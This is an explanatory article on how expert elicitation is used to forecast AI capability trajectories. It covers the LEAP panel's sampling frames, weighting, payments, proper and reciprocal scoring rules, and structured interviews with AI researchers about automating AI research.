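# Expert elicitation for estimating AI capability trajectories: interviews, payment, consensus and disagreement

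## What expert elicitation is and why it is used for AI

Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining experts' judgements about something uncertain, usually as probabilities or ranges. Engineers, regulators and scientists use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody can yet measure, such as the chance that a reactor's safety valve sticks or the share of food poisoning that comes from poultry. For AI, most of the numbers concern when AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work and how much faster progress will go once they can.

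Expert elicitation differs from informally asking an expert because it follows a set procedure. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the methods the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tried for judging AI, define the field as "structured group techniques for the elicitation of judgements of uncertain quantities". The organisers decide who answers, exactly what the question means, what form an answer takes and how they will combine the answers, and they publish these decisions with the result. Another team can then repeat the exercise with other people, and anyone can later compare the answers with what happened.

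Expert elicitation can also address questions about the present. The OECD's work began in 2016, when it asked computer scientists whether the AI of the day could answer the questions in its survey of adult skills. The answer was knowable in principle, but the evidence was scattered across technical papers that no education ministry could put together for itself.

### Polls, markets and trend lines

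An opinion poll measures what a population thinks, so it needs a representative sample, and no sincere answer is wrong. Expert elicitation estimates an unknown quantity, and experts can get it wrong. Organisers therefore choose people for their knowledge and ask how uncertain they are. They may also show the experts data or one another's answers, which would invalidate a poll. The distinction is not always clear, since Baret and colleagues count a questionnaire that experts fill in once, alone, as the simplest kind of elicitation.

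In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. A market needs enough people who want to bet and an event whose outcome someone can determine, preferably soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog essay from November 2026, says that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, and that disputes over wording spoil some of those. In an expert elicitation, researchers can ask a dozen specialists about 2040, or about what would follow from an event that may never occur. They can also ask the specialists to explain their reasoning, which a market price doesn't show.

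An analyst can extrapolate a trend without consulting experts by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to a later date. This takes little effort and anyone can check it, but it still relies on the analyst's judgment that the measurement is the right one and that the curve will hold. Experts in an elicitation usually know the trend already, and much of what they add is an opinion on whether it will continue.

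According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions, though in tests about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, reports strong interest in testing simulated experts, because human experts are scarce and expensive, but also concern that nobody has yet validated simulated experts on questions of this kind.

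### How to read an expert's answer

Suppose an organiser asks an expert what share of American working hours generative AI will assist in 2030. An answer of "perhaps a fifth" does not show how sure the expert is, so the organiser can instead ask for a quantile forecast. This gives values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities, commonly 25%, 50% and 75%. If the expert gives 9%, 18% and 30%, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the share will be below 9% and a 50% chance that it will be between 9% and 30%. She thinks it is equally likely to be above or below 18%. For a yes-or-no event, a single probability is enough.

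The 30% is invented, but the other two figures come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes a monthly survey, LEAP, of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The word "median" has two meanings here. The 50% value is the median of one person's forecast, while the "median expert" is the person whose answer to a given question falls in the middle of everyone's answers. The 9% and the 18% may therefore come from different people.

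Summaries of expert forecasts can easily omit the conditions attached to them. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. An expert who held exactly those views would put 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, on AGI by 2050, and would reach 50% only some years later. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't reach that agreement before 2100.

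Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy should occur. Over many quantile forecasts, the true value should fall below the forecaster's 25% value about a quarter of the time. A single outcome is almost no evidence of whether someone is well calibrated. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without being informative, for example by giving 50% to heads on every coin toss, which doesn't help anyone predict how a particular toss will land.

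Nobody can check a forecast for 2040 today, so organisers often include superforecasters, people who were very accurate in past forecasting tournaments. In the LEAP study, a superforecaster is someone who finished in the top 2% in a year of a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most of the questions they answered there were about geopolitics, so their skill may not fully carry over to AI, and they have mostly underestimated recent AI progress.

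### From bomb targets to food safety

The modern practice began at RAND, a research institute in California that worked for the US Air Force. In the 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked specialists there to estimate, as a Soviet planner would, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. They used what became the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

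The practice of documenting expert elicitation came from nuclear safety, where Norman Rasmussen's team recorded every step of its work with experts for the 1975 American reactor safety study so that other scientists could review it. The recorded estimates differed widely, which raised the problem of which experts a regulator should believe. In a 1991 book, Roger Cooke proposed testing experts on questions from their own field with known answers and giving more weight to those who did well. Volcanologists and climate scientists also adopted structured elicitation, and the World Health Organization used it to estimate how much of the burden of certain diseases is foodborne.

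Researchers were late to apply expert elicitation to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review that found 13 Delphi studies between 2014 and 2024 on the future of AI, some of them limited to narrow areas such as health care or manufacturing.

### Why measurement does not settle the matter

AI researchers measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. But benchmarks saturate, meaning that systems come to solve nearly all the problems and the scores no longer distinguish one system from another. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026); the median LEAP expert had expected 75% by 2030. Forecasters also can't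 use benchmark scores to predict far ahead because, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, tests hard enough for the systems of later years do not exist yet.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to get around this with a scale that spans many tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the 50% time horizon in hours and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls. A system with an *h* of four hours and a *b* of 1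 has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

People easily misread a time horizon as how long a system can work unattended, but systems usually finish the tasks used to measure it several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also cautions that the human timings better reflect a newcomer to a project than someone who knows it well, and that the tasks are tidier than most paid work.

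This scale also began to reach its limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from that month, ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR had warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks call for judgement. One required AI systems to design new evaluations for METR, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

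A deeper objection is that capability has no agreed unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares two popular charts of AI progress. Progress looks steady on an index that pools many benchmarks, but accelerates sharply when measured by time horizons. Lewis holds that the charts show much the same progress on different axes, and that neither axis measures capability in equal steps. If time horizons did, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would exceed all the progress before it. Scores are usually good enough to rank systems, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the differences are, which is what a claim that progress is speeding up depends on.

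Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. Four months at one company is weak evidence about a long-run trend, but the gap shows why someone has to judge how benchmark results carry over to real work.

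Meanwhile, policymakers cannot postpone their decisions. The OECD wanted its ratings for planning schools and employment policy, where changes take years to have any effect. As Murphy and colleagues observe, policymakers consult experts anyway, so the choice is whether to keep a record.

### Why so many questions concern AI research

Organisers keep returning to AI research automation, in which AI systems do work that human AI researchers and engineers now do. It matters more than the automation of accountancy, for example, because it could feed back on itself. Systems that speed up AI research help to produce better systems, which speed it up further. Past rates of progress would then be a poor guide to future ones, though some people doubt that the effect would be so dramatic. LEAP devoted most of a late-2025 survey round to this mechanism and its effects on AI companies, as the institute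 explained in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to find out where doubters and believers disagree. They asked for the probability that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress was measured in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. For example, a system trained with twice the computing power, using methods that need half as much for the same result, counts as a fourfold gain. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%, but with 18 people these figures are only suggestive. Measuring effective compute also requires judgement, because no single benchmark can establish when two very different systems perform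 equally well. The question left that decision to an imagined panel of experts.

Direct evidence has since become available, but it is hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work at the company. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Yet employees using the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves finished models.

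There is no formula for converting a twelvefold gain in reported productivity into a rate of progress. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders have even less evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that both alarmed and sceptical people complained about this.

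### The stages of an elicitation

Designs differ, but most elicitations go through these steps in roughly this order.

1. The organisers decide what they need to know and turn it into questions, each with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a forecasting question will be judged.
2. They choose and invite the experts, and settle what to pay them.
3. They brief the experts on definitions and past data. A slip here reaches every answer: LEAP showed its panel a starting value of 2% for AI-assisted working hours, and a later version of the source put it nearer 4%.
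4. Each expert answers alone, in an interview or a written survey, and gives reasons. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.
5. In many designs the experts then see or discuss one another's answers, and may change their own.
6. The organisers combine the answers into a group estimate, through agreement, arithmetic or both.
7. They report the disagreement that remains, with the reasons on each side.
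8. Once the outcome is known, they score the forecasts.

Organisers often have to return to the first step after a pilot. METR and the institute defined their threefold acceleration carefully, but the participants' written reasons still suggested that some had understood it differently from others.

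## Choosing, inviting and paying the experts

No register of AI experts exists, so the organisers of an elicitation must first decide who counts as an expert and then find records that identify such people. The resulting list of possible invitees is called the sampling frame. The elicitation's answers depend heavily on who is on that list and who agrees to take part.

### Building a sampling frame

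For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues wanted the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI. They looked for them in computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy.

For computer science, the LEAP team took the 200 most cited authors of AI papers published since 2012. Citations accumulate over a career, so ranking by total citations selects mostly senior people. The team therefore added 100 earlier-career authors, ranked after dividing each paper's citations by its age, and the lead authors of the papers that reviewers rated highest at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. The literature search included topics such as medical imaging and earthquake warning, so a computer scientist could enter the sampling frame without having worked on the general-purpose models behind many of LEAP's questions.

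The economists were highly cited authors on AI and technological change, and current and former members of a standing panel of prominent American economists. For industry, the team listed people credited with building the largest or best-performing models, and picked technical staff at random from AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, it picked five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes. It also invited everyone on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of influential people in AI and sorted them into the four groups.

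Public records limit a sampling frame as much as the definition of an expert does. Murphy and colleagues hoped to list 550 people from the heavily funded companies but could identify only 370. Knowledgeable people are hard to invite when their employers publish no author lists or staff pages.

The team began with a sampling frame of 1,773 names and expanded it to 4,013 because the first list did not yield enough participants. The table groups people by the community in which the team first found them, and "took part" means they completed at least one survey.

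| Community | Initial frame | Full frame | Took part | Share of full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Policy researchers were about three times as likely to take part as people in industry. The table covers 280 of the panel's 339 experts. Most of the others presumably came through referrals, because invitees could recommend other people, which led to another 172 invitations. The danger of this method, called snowball sampling, is that people recommend friends who think as they do. LEAP asked each person for two names they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. A recommended person had to qualify under one of the other criteria or have at least 1,000 citations (300 for doctoral students and other junior researchers),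 though these rules excluded only seven people who had enrolled.

The team sorted participants again after they reported their current jobs. The final panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. LEAP also invited 67 superforecasters and ended up with 60, a far higher acceptance rate than that of any expert group.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, needed a different pool of experts because they were asking about growth, employment and inequality. They mainly approached economists, whom they divided into specialists in the economics of AI, specialists in growth and technological change, and famous economists such as Nobel laureates. They also approached AI companies and think tanks, much as LEAP had. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 (3%) completed the survey. They kept the 69 economists,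 27 people from industry and 25 from policy who met their criteria.

The two projects ended with almost the same number of economists, but of different kinds. In the 2026 study, 43 of the 69 specialised in growth and technology, and only two came from the famous group. A headline about what "economists expect" would rest mainly on the growth and technology specialists, and readers would learn almost nothing from it about what Nobel laureates think.

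Sampling frames of thousands suit online surveys. Interviews take far more of the organisers' time, so they use smaller samples. Field and colleagues, for example, recruited 25 researchers. With so few people, proportions mean little, and covering the main positions in the field matters more.

### Who accepts and who declines

More than nine in ten of the experts LEAP invited did not take part. If their forecasts would have differed substantially from those of the experts who did, the results suffer from nonresponse bias. Organisers cannot check this directly because they don't have the missing forecasts, so they compare the two groups using information from public records.

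Murphy and colleagues found that respondents differed little in prominence from those invited, with the top-cited computer scientists averaging 120,000 citations among respondents and 148,000 among invitees. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to do the most good, were over-represented, at 14% of the sampling frame and 28% of respondents. The team's broad definition of such ties included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or global catastrophes, so the category reflects professional concern about AI risk as well as membership of the movement. Staff of the top AI labs were under-represented, at 18% of the frame and 8% of respondents.

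People who ignore an invitation rarely explain why, so we can only guess why some experts take part and others don't. Someone who worries about advanced AI may think a forecasting survey is worth an evening a month, while a lab engineer may be short of time or need a manager's permission.

In the economists' study, experienced and eminent economists were less likely to take part. Economists with more than 20 years' experience made up 57% of the sampling frame but 26% of participants. Those with over 10,000 citations made up 26% of the frame and 10% of participants, and North Americans made up 55% and 35%. The survey took eight hours on average, which may have put off busy people.

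A panel that runs for several rounds can also lose members. In LEAP, 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first, though the next drop was only 4%. Those who stay may be unusually interested in the subject or unusually confident that they have something to add.

### Reweighting the answers

Pollsters deal with a lopsided sample by counting some answers more heavily than others. Suppose that respondents with ties to Effective Altruism give some event a 40% chance on average and everyone else gives it 20%. (The percentages of opinion here are invented, but the shares of people are LEAP's.) The plain average is

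0.28 × 40% + 0.72 × 20% = 25.6%.

To restore the proportions of the frame, the organiser gives each respondent with such ties a weight of 0.14/0.28, or 0.5, and each of the others a weight of 0.86/0.72, or about 1.19. The average becomes

0.14 × 40% + 0.86 × 20% = 22.8%.

LEAP had to correct for several characteristics at once: experience, age, gender, continent, education, lab employment and ties to Effective Altruism. Most combinations of these would contain one person or nobody, so LEAP used raking, which needs only the overall total for each characteristic. The organiser adjusts the weights until the sample matches the frame on age, say, then adjusts them again to match on continent. The second step slightly disturbs the match on age, so the organiser repeats the adjustments for all the characteristics until the weights settle. LEAP's weighted sample came close to its targets, with 12%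 tied to Effective Altruism and 16% employed at top labs.

Weighting hardly changed LEAP's main results, and its effects in the economists' study were mostly small too. An exception was the median economist's forecast of American labour-force participation in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, which fell from 58% to 55% when Karger and colleagues weighted for experience and continent. That is a noticeable shift, given that the rate is now about 62%, but it is well within the range of uncertainty the economists gave.

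Weighting also makes an estimate less precise, because the result depends on fewer people. To bring lab staff from 8% of the sample up to 18%, each must count 2.25 times. The effective size of a weighted sample is approximately the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, a standard approximation. With this correction alone, 100 respondents would carry about as much information as 88 unweighted ones. Correcting for more characteristics usually lowers the effective size further. In the economists' study, the most heavily weighted person counted nearly 13 times as much as the least heavily weighted.

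Weighting assumes that, within each category, the people who answered resemble those who did not. If, in the invented example, nine in ten of the invitees without ties to Effective Altruism declined, and those who declined would have said 15% instead of 20%, the average for that category would be 15.5% and the average for the frame about 18.9%. The weighted estimate would still be 22.8%, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. The same problem arises if the lab employees who answer are those least involved in the newest models. Raking would multiply the weight of their answers by 2.25 without bringing the survey any closer to the views of their better-informed colleagues.

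Weighting cannot represent people whom the organisers never listed, or make two famous economists a fair sample of famous economists. At best it reproduces the sampling frame, which itself reflects the organisers' choices. LEAP gave each of its four communities a quarter of the total weight, although people in industry were 36% of those invited and policy researchers 16%. No fact about AI determines how much weight an economist's opinion should get relative to an engineer's. LEAP's choice probably did little harm, because the four groups' forecasts differed only slightly.

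### What the experts receive

LEAP pays each expert a $2,000 honorarium for a year of 12 surveys, regardless of their answers, and reduces it in proportion to the number of surveys they miss. Superforecasters get half as much. Dividing each payment by the group's median completion time gives an approximate hourly rate.

| Group | Payment per survey | Median time | Implied hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
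| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| General public | $8.00 | 29 minutes | $17 |

These rates are upper limits, because the survey's timer stops when a participant leaves the page, even to look something up. Murphy and colleagues put the public's rate at $13.71 an hour, which implies that the survey took 35 minutes. Still, the superforecasters spent twice as long as the experts for half the money. They also wrote more. 47% of their explanations ran past 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. The fees presumably reflect what each group could earn elsewhere, and they are a poor guide to how much work participants do.

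The 2026 study of economists paid experts $100 an hour and superforecasters $60 an hour, for five to ten hours. An expert received between $500 and $1,000 for a single long survey. Members of the public got $30, which the team later raised to $40. Earlier surveys of AI researchers, including the large ones that Katja Grace and colleagues ran, also paid people for taking part, regardless of accuracy. Another standing panel, described in the Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel*, rewards both participation and accuracy by offering a $300 bonus to forecasters who complete 12 months and finish in the more accurate half.

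Response rates from these projects don't show how payment affects whether AI experts take part. LEAP had a response rate of roughly 8%, while the economists' study, which offered a larger single payment, had 3%. But LEAP asked for under an hour at a time and the economists' study asked for a full working day, and they approached different people. To isolate the effect of the fee, an organiser would have to offer different amounts to invitees at random. There is better evidence about how payment affects effort and accuracy, from studies that changed how payment depends on the answer.

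### Scoring a forecast so that honesty pays

An honorarium gives an expert no financial reason to think hard or to report an unfashionable belief. Organisers can add an accuracy prize, a payment that depends on how close a forecast comes to the outcome. This requires a formula for scoring forecasts against outcomes, and an obvious formula can be badly flawed.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, from a public forecasting site, gives as an example a rule under which the score equals the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who says 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. This looks reasonable, since better forecasts get higher scores. But take an expert who believes that an event has a 20% chance and reports a probability *r*. Her expected score is

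0.2*r* + 0.8(1 − *r*) = 0.8 − 0.6*r*,

which is highest when *r* is zero. The rule would pay her to declare the event impossible, although she believes that it will happen one time in five.

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best known is the Brier score, which LEAP uses for yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so a lower score is better. The same expert now expects to score

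0.2(1 − *r*)² + 0.8*r*² = (*r* − 0.2)² + 0.16.

The squared term is smallest when *r* is 0.2. If she reports her real belief, she expects a score of 0.16. Reporting 0% would raise this to 0.20 and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25, so overstating or understating her confidence worsens her expected score. The 0.16 comes from the uncertainty of the event, and she cannot reduce it by changing her report. However, the rule penalizes small departures only slightly. Reporting 25% would worsen her expected score by only 0.0025, so she has little reason to work out whether she believes 20% or 25%.

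LEAP scores quantile forecasts with a different formula. For her 25% value, an expert loses 0.75 points for each unit the value is too high and 0.25 points for each unit it is too low. Raising the value slightly therefore adds 0.75 points per unit to her penalty if the outcome is below the value, and removes 0.25 points per unit if the outcome is above it. The expected increase and decrease are equal when the chance of an outcome below the value is 25%, because 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 × 0.25. For the 75% value the two penalties are swapped, and for the 50% value they are equal.

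When LEAP asks for a single number instead of a set of quantiles, it scores the answer by squared error, so the best answer is the mean of the expert's probability distribution. For a skewed quantity, the mean can be far from the median. An expert who thinks that investment will probably stay near its present level but might grow tenfold should give a much higher mean than median. Two experts with identical beliefs could therefore give different figures if one was asked for a single number and the other for quantiles.

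### Prizes for accuracy and for reasons

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if payment rises in step with the score. Witkowski (2021) observes in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that such payment is rare outside experimental laboratories. Most organisers rank the forecasters and give prizes only to those at the top, which changes how a sensible contestant should forecast.

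If 100 entrants in a one-question contest all believe that an event has a 20% chance and all report 20%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. An entrant who reports 0% instead has a worse expected Brier score, but she beats all the others if the event does not happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. With more questions, luck partly evens out, and the incentive to report extreme forecasts weakens but does not disappear. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite earlier work showing that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. One solution is to draw the winner by lottery and make each person's chance of winning rise in proportion to their score, so that a better expected score always means a higher expected payment.

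Organisers also have to compare people who answered different questions, and raw Brier scores favour those who forecast only easy events. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) explains that researchers usually adjust scores for difficulty and judge skill across many questions to reduce the effect of luck. LEAP also adjusts for difficulty, and it designs its prizes so that answering another question can never reduce a participant's chance of winning. Otherwise a cautious expert might skip the hard questions, where an honest opinion is often most useful.

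Rewarding accuracy is harder when questions resolve far in the future. Suppose an expert in 2025 stands to win $100 for an accurate forecast about 2040. If she discounts future money at 5% a year, the prize is worth about $48 to her today, and less if she doubts that the organisers will still be there to pay it. LEAP includes questions that resolve sooner, some at the end of 2025, partly to find out whether forecasters who are accurate in the short term tend to hold particular views about the long term.

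Organisers can judge an expert's reasons immediately, and both projects offer prizes for good ones. LEAP uses both people and language models as judges, and keeps the criteria secret so that nobody can tailor their answers to them. The economists' study promised ten prizes of $500. That averages $34 for each of the 147 experts who completed the survey, compared with at least $500 each in fees, so the prizes can only have been a modest incentive.

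Such prizes encourage experts to explain their reasoning, which helps others understand later why two forecasts differ. They do not directly reward accuracy, since a clear and well-informed argument can support a forecast that turns out wrong, and an expert with sound instincts may explain them badly. The judges also cannot yet know which arguments will hold up, so they may favour familiar ones. Keeping the criteria secret stops experts from gaming them but also stops outsiders from checking for this bias.

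### When the answer comes too late

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for the gravest risks, because feedback about accuracy arrives slowly and nobody has good short-term indicators of the long-run outcome. It proposes scoring forecasters partly on how well they predict one another's judgements, mainly through reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues designed for questions that nobody can resolve (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021).

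An organiser randomly divides the forecasters into groups and asks each forecaster to predict the estimates of another group's members. Those who come closest earn the most. Payment doesn't depend on the actual outcome, so the organiser can pay forecasters within days. The method also suits conditional questions, which may never resolve.

The hope is that the groups will settle on the truth, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why they might. Two people who must meet in a city without consulting each other will look for a place that each expects the other to choose. Similarly, if every forecaster expects the other group to aim for accuracy, the most accurate estimate is the natural one to choose.

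Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose outcomes later became known. They recruited 1,284 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and gave them ten forecasting tasks. They randomly assigned each person to reciprocal scoring, to a proper scoring rule based on the real outcome, or to a control group with neither incentive. Both scored groups were more accurate than the control group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than proper scoring, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, the two scored groups also spent about the same amount of time and consulted a similar number of sources.

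This is good evidence that rewarding accuracy improves forecasts, at least among people who answer online questions for modest sums. It may not carry over to a professor who already earns the equivalent of $227 an hour from LEAP and cares more about her reputation than about a prize. It is also weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring than it appears because, according to the review, the experiment was closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to the full method, in which groups predict one another. A second study did apply the method to a question without an observable outcome, so it could demonstrate the procedure but not test whether the answers were right.

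The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for guessing what their peers will say. The review classes it as a form of "output agreement", in which participants earn money when their answers match. Suppose an expert has seen unpublished results and believes that some capability has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. If she expects the other group to say 20%, then 20% is her most profitable answer, so the scheme discourages her from using the knowledge for which the organisers invited her. Even when nobody has private information, forecasters could converge on a round number or the previous survey's median instead of their best estimates. If they all share a bias, the payments will reinforce it.

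Predicting what a panel will say is different from predicting what will happen, even for a perfectly honest person. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even ideal reasoning can give one number for what LEAP's own panellists would say in 2030 and another for what will happen.

How much the objection matters depends on who has the useful knowledge. If most of it is public and the difficulty is getting people to think carefully, reciprocal scoring can motivate them at little cost. If a few insiders know something the others don't, reciprocal scoring could cause their contribution to be lost in the consensus. Both situations occur in AI, and the second is especially likely for questions about what labs have built but not released.

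LEAP had not used reciprocal scoring in its first three surveys, and the institute was still running experiments to decide which method of this kind to adopt. For some questions without a reliable source of data, it plans instead to wait until the resolution date and then ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value. Forecasters must wait for their scores, but the panel can take into account what has happened since the forecasts were made.

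### Conflicts of interest and limits on payment

A fee of $166.67 is small compared with the interests that some panellists have in the subject. Of LEAP's 76 industry experts, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. An employee who owns shares may gain if the public expects rapid progress, and a policy researcher may find it easier to raise money if the public is worried. An employer can affect even honest people's opinions, and an accuracy prize of a few hundred dollars is unlikely to cancel the effect. But LEAP quotes its experts' reasons without naming them, which reduces what each could gain by slanting an answer.

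Insiders also raise the opposite problem, because they may already know the answer. An employee who has seen an unreleased model's test results could win a prize for forecasting them, and might reveal a company secret. Several LEAP panellists decline to answer particular questions for this reason. They are right to do so, but the survey loses some of its best-informed answers where they would be most valuable. People who skip questions also finish quickly, which makes careless participants harder to identify. Murphy and colleagues therefore excluded people only if they both averaged under 15 minutes a survey and wrote fewer than ten words per explanation. This removed 2 experts and 35 members of the public.

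Some experts cannot freely accept a fee. Companies and public bodies often restrict their staff's outside income or require approval for it, and immigration rules can also restrict it. The Social Science Prediction Platform asks forecasters who are in the United States on a visa to contact its staff about payment. An organiser can offer to pay a charity instead or let the person take part unpaid, since the fee may otherwise deter some experts.

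Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has long funded work on the risks of advanced AI, paid for the economists' study and, together with the donor Craig Falls, for LEAP. LEAP's median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading labs did, so the results do not look like an attempt to spread alarm. A funder's preferences could still affect which questions organisers ask and whom they invite, even if nobody interferes with the answers. Outsiders can look for such influence only because both teams published their questions and described how they built their sampling frames.

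## How a structured interview is run

A semi-structured interview has a fixed list of topics and definitions, but the interviewer may ask follow-up questions. The fixed list makes different people's answers comparable, and the follow-ups help the interviewer find out what an estimate depends on. LEAP, by contrast, collects written reasons, and its team can't easily go back to 339 people to ask what they meant.

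Three published studies used such interviews to ask AI researchers about automating their own work. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a report for the research group Epoch AI, used hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson, 2025) draws on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each.

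### Consent and shared definitions

Field and colleagues began by reading each participant a script. It explained the purpose of the study and said that participants could skip any question and could withdraw or change their answers within 48 hours. The script also said that participants were speaking for themselves, not their employers, and that any published quotation would identify them only by a number and an occupational group. The questions started once the participant said "I confirm".

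People at AI companies may say little without such assurances. Forethought's interviewers also promised not to ask for sensitive details of current work, and offered to show participants the report before publication. But anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small field. Field and colleagues list their participants by role, but their appendix gives a university alongside one doctoral student's quotations, which makes the student much easier to identify. The student may have agreed to this, since participants could waive their anonymity.

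The interviewer also has to make sure everyone is talking about the same thing. Field and colleagues asked about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They considered a stricter definition, which required systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. They rejected it because they did not want to lead participants towards one scenario. But the coding assistants of 2025 arguably met the looser definition already, so two participants could agree that such systems were coming while imagining very different systems.

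Forethought used a much more specific scenario. Participants had to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, for a 900-fold increase in intellectual labour. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, with enough extra to run the copies. The interviewers had answers ready for likely questions, such as whether the copies could switch to other jobs (they could), so that everyone who asked heard the same thing. But such a precise scenario may never occur. One participant thought it highly unlikely that AI systems would match humans in everything except speed, because they would probably be much better at some tasks and worse at others.

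### From the working day to a prediction

Owen started by asking participants to describe a typical day. His plan allowed 5 minutes for the introduction, 10 to 20 for the person's work, 10 to 20 for predictions, 20 to 40 for two sample tasks that might be used to test AI systems, and 5 to 20 for testing in general. The upper limits total 105 minutes, so the interviewer had to keep choosing which answers to pursue to fit within an hour.

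Talking about the work first reminds experts of all it involves. Owen's participants described forming hypotheses as vital but fairly quick, while engineering and debugging took up much of their time. An expert who has just explained this is less likely to base a prediction about "research" only on its most creative moments. Forethought's interviewers first asked each researcher to choose a past project that had taken at least a month and estimate how long it would take in the scenario. Only then did they ask about the overall pace of AI progress.

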